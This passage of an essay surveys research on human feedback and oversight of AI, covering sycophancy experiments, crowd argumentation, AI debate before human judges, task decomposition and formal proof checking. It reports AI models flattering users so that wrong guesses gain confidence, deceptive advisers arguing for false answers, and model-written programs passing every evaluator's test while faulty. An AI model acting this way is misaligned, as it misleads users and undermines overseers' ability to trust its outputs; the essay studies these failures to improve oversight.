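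In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The emails were about equally good with every version. Participants weren't choosing between true and false answers, so the studies don't show that they preferred falsehoods. But a developer who relied on their satisfaction ratings would have rejected the most accurate version.

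Agreement can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), about 500 people tried to discover a hidden rule, "even numbers". Flattering feedback made them less likely to find it. People whose feedback confirmed their guess became 9.5 points more confident on average, while those whose feedback contradicted it became 20.6 points less confident. An operator who weights answers by confidence could therefore give extra weight to people whose wrong guesses had been confirmed.

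*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares models' messages with those of people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The models' messages were longer and more complex, expressed more conviction, and hedged less. Length and complexity alone did not seem to be enough to persuade people, but they may work when combined with a confident tone. People who had resisted a deceptive model once were much less likely to follow it later. That might mean players can learn to resist, or only that some people are harder to persuade.

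### Workers who argue with each other

Combining votes cannot correct an item that most people get wrong, but a worker who knows the answer might be able to explain it to the others. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had Mechanical Turk workers decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were counterintuitive. For example, holding national office counted as having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as having lived there. Some workers wrote down their reasons, and later workers who disagreed saw those reasons and could change their answers.

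On 20 difficult sentences, a majority vote was right 58 percent of the time, and a method like Dawid and Skene's was right 64 percent of the time. *MicroTalk* reached 84 percent on the same budget.

Exchanging arguments alone did not achieve this. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up right answers because of bad arguments as gave up wrong answers because of good ones. Showing workers an argument for each side at the outset did not help either. The best results came from workers whose own explanations scored as complex on a readability formula. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 78 percent when they reconsidered, compared with 71 percent for workers in general. Selecting workers this way would be less useful now, since anyone can paste in complex text from a chatbot.

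A bigger weakness is that the correct answer to all 20 sentences was "true", so a worker who always chose "true" would have scored 100 percent. The experiment shows that arguments can correct people who wrongly answer "false", but it cannot show how many would have accepted a persuasive argument for a false claim.

*MicroTalk*'s workers never talked to each other directly. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) let workers argue in real time over several turns. On the same kind of task, this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems. In a second test on *Codenames*, a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. Live discussion seems to help when a worker can point to a rule or clue that the other has missed.

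### Two models argue before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models defend opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. That setup is harsher than ordinary use, where a chatbot is usually right more than half the time.

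| Experiment | What judges could rely on | Unaided or beforehand | After one adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Up to five minutes with the story | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Verified quotes from a hidden story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Arguments citing scientific sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
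| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Arguments only | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave judges written arguments and counter-arguments. The judges could also look at the story, and those who saw no arguments still had relevant excerpts. The arguments did not help. Accuracy fell slightly with them, but the drop was not statistically significant.

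Debate did better when judges could not read the story but could trust the quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most from a university debating team, and software that marked which quotations came word for word from the story. In 46 percent of the judges' mistakes, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped too early. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

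A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the 88 percent in the table, using newer models as debaters. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of such judges, accuracy fell with single advisers because judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not they were right. In a debate, an opponent can use the same persuasive skill to challenge the other side.

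Debate helps less when people already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 as judges. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer 49 percent of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with one adviser and 9 percent of debates.

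Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 non-experts on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. Debate improved accuracy significantly, but only about 90 people judged a debate on their own, so their 57.6 percent accuracy afterward is not clearly better than chance.

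When a group's votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before a debate to 65.3 percent after it. When groups talked the question over instead, their accuracy barely changed (63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after). An operator would do better to collect separate votes after a debate than to have players discuss the question. Keeping only the most confident judgements also helped. About a quarter of all judgements had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75 percent of those were right.

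These experiments gave judges two answers, one of which was always right, but two real models might both be wrong. Debate is also slow. A session took about 11 minutes in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, while a pair in the ESP Game had about ten seconds per image. The judges' task also gets harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four ways to supervise a stronger system. Debate worked best for any given gap in ability, but all four worked less often as the gap grew.

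### Smaller parts and better-qualified players

A player who cannot judge a whole program may still be able to judge one step of it. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers repair faulty programs that a model had written. Another model first divided some of the programs into simpler parts, each with a description of what it should do. With this help, non-experts repaired 63 percent of the programs instead of 30 percent, and experts repaired 90 percent instead of 57 percent.

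Dividing easy problems into parts helped little, and a bad division can make a problem harder to solve. People could not tell by looking which of two divisions would help more, and chose correctly 49.5 percent of the time. A designer therefore has to measure which divisions work.

The "non-experts" could already solve medium-level programming problems. Without help, they spent at least 74 minutes on a repair, not much less than the average ESP Game player spent on the game in total. Small mistakes also add up across a program's parts. If players judge each of ten parts correctly 95 percent of the time, they judge all ten correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Somebody must also check that the parts fit together.

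Without help, experts repaired nearly twice as many programs as non-experts, so an operator might instead send difficult items to qualified players. These players should know that their partners are qualified too, as in the themed rooms proposed for the ESP Game.

To find players who can recognize convincing wrong answers, the operator needs known-answer items that are as deceptive as the real ones. Suppose one player in ten is an expert who judges convincing wrong answers correctly 90 percent of the time, while everyone else does so 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of five random players is right about 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five experts 99 percent. The operator admits anyone who gets at least eight out of ten known-answer items right. If those items are as deceptive as the real ones, 98 percent of the people admitted are experts. If they are easy enough for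 non-experts to get 80 percent right, only 13 percent of the people admitted are experts.

Writing deceptive items requires an expert or a program that can establish the correct answer. Matching players by expertise can therefore get more use out of a small amount of expert work, but cannot replace it.

### The case for crowds and the case for checkers

Supporters of crowd feedback can argue that people have failed mostly when they had nothing to check. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had verified quotations and an opponent to expose weak arguments, came close to the 89 percent that people achieve by reading the whole story. Non-experts who were given clearer programs matched unaided experts. Experts are scarce, and without help they failed to repair 43 percent of the programs. On this view, developers should spend their money on making answers possible to check, so that many people could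 supply the labels.

On the other hand, 88 percent accuracy still leaves one label in eight wrong, even after a long and carefully prepared task. Models have also overtaken people on some of these questions. In 2024, human judges of debates were more accurate than model judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, five commercial models were right 85 to 93 percent of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people were after reading one. Many participants held false beliefs, so the comparison is unfair to people in general, but it gives a developer little reason to ask untrained players such questions.

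Mathematics now provides the clearest cases where players' votes would add nothing, because a computer can check the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later.

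The same method works for some properties of software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result rules out a type of crash for certain programs on inputs up to a set size, but it does not establish that those programs do what their users want. A specialist still has to decide which properties matter and whether the formal statement expresses them.

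Ordinary program tests offer weaker protection, as shown by the programs that passed every evaluator's test. Medical advice has no equivalent of Lean. A program can compare a dose with a published limit, and a player can confirm that a quotation appears in a guideline, but only a clinician can decide whether the guideline fits a particular patient.

The case for having answers checked is stronger for questions of fact. Once an answer is made checkable, a program can often do the checking, and the rest usually needs an expert. Players are useful for the steps in between, which require reading or looking but no special knowledge.

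### Judgements that no checker settles

Some questions have no correct answer for an expert or a program to find, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, whether it should help write a cruel but legal satire, or whether an extra year of life is worth a treatment's side effects. A doctor can estimate how long the patient will live, but not how much the patient would give up for the extra time. Even in mathematics, a proof checker does not measure everything people want from a proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal wrote that the real goal is understanding, and that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it.

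Methods that improve factual answers can do harm when the questions are about preferences or values. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier studies of argument between workers mostly assumed that every disagreement could be resolved. If a persuasive player talks a minority out of its preferences, the labels become more uniform, and the developer loses the information it wanted. Choosing players by expertise would also leave out many of the people whose values matter. For such questions, it matters more that players answer honestly and resemble the people the model will serve.

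Many preference comparisons ask about tone and accuracy at once. A player who prefers one reply about a drug may like its tone, believe its facts, or believe the facts because of the tone. Developers can separate these questions by having players rate whether a reply is kind and clear while a clinician checks the dose. Naveed and Fain's participants could judge well which version felt respectful, and their ratings would mislead a developer only if used to measure accuracy.
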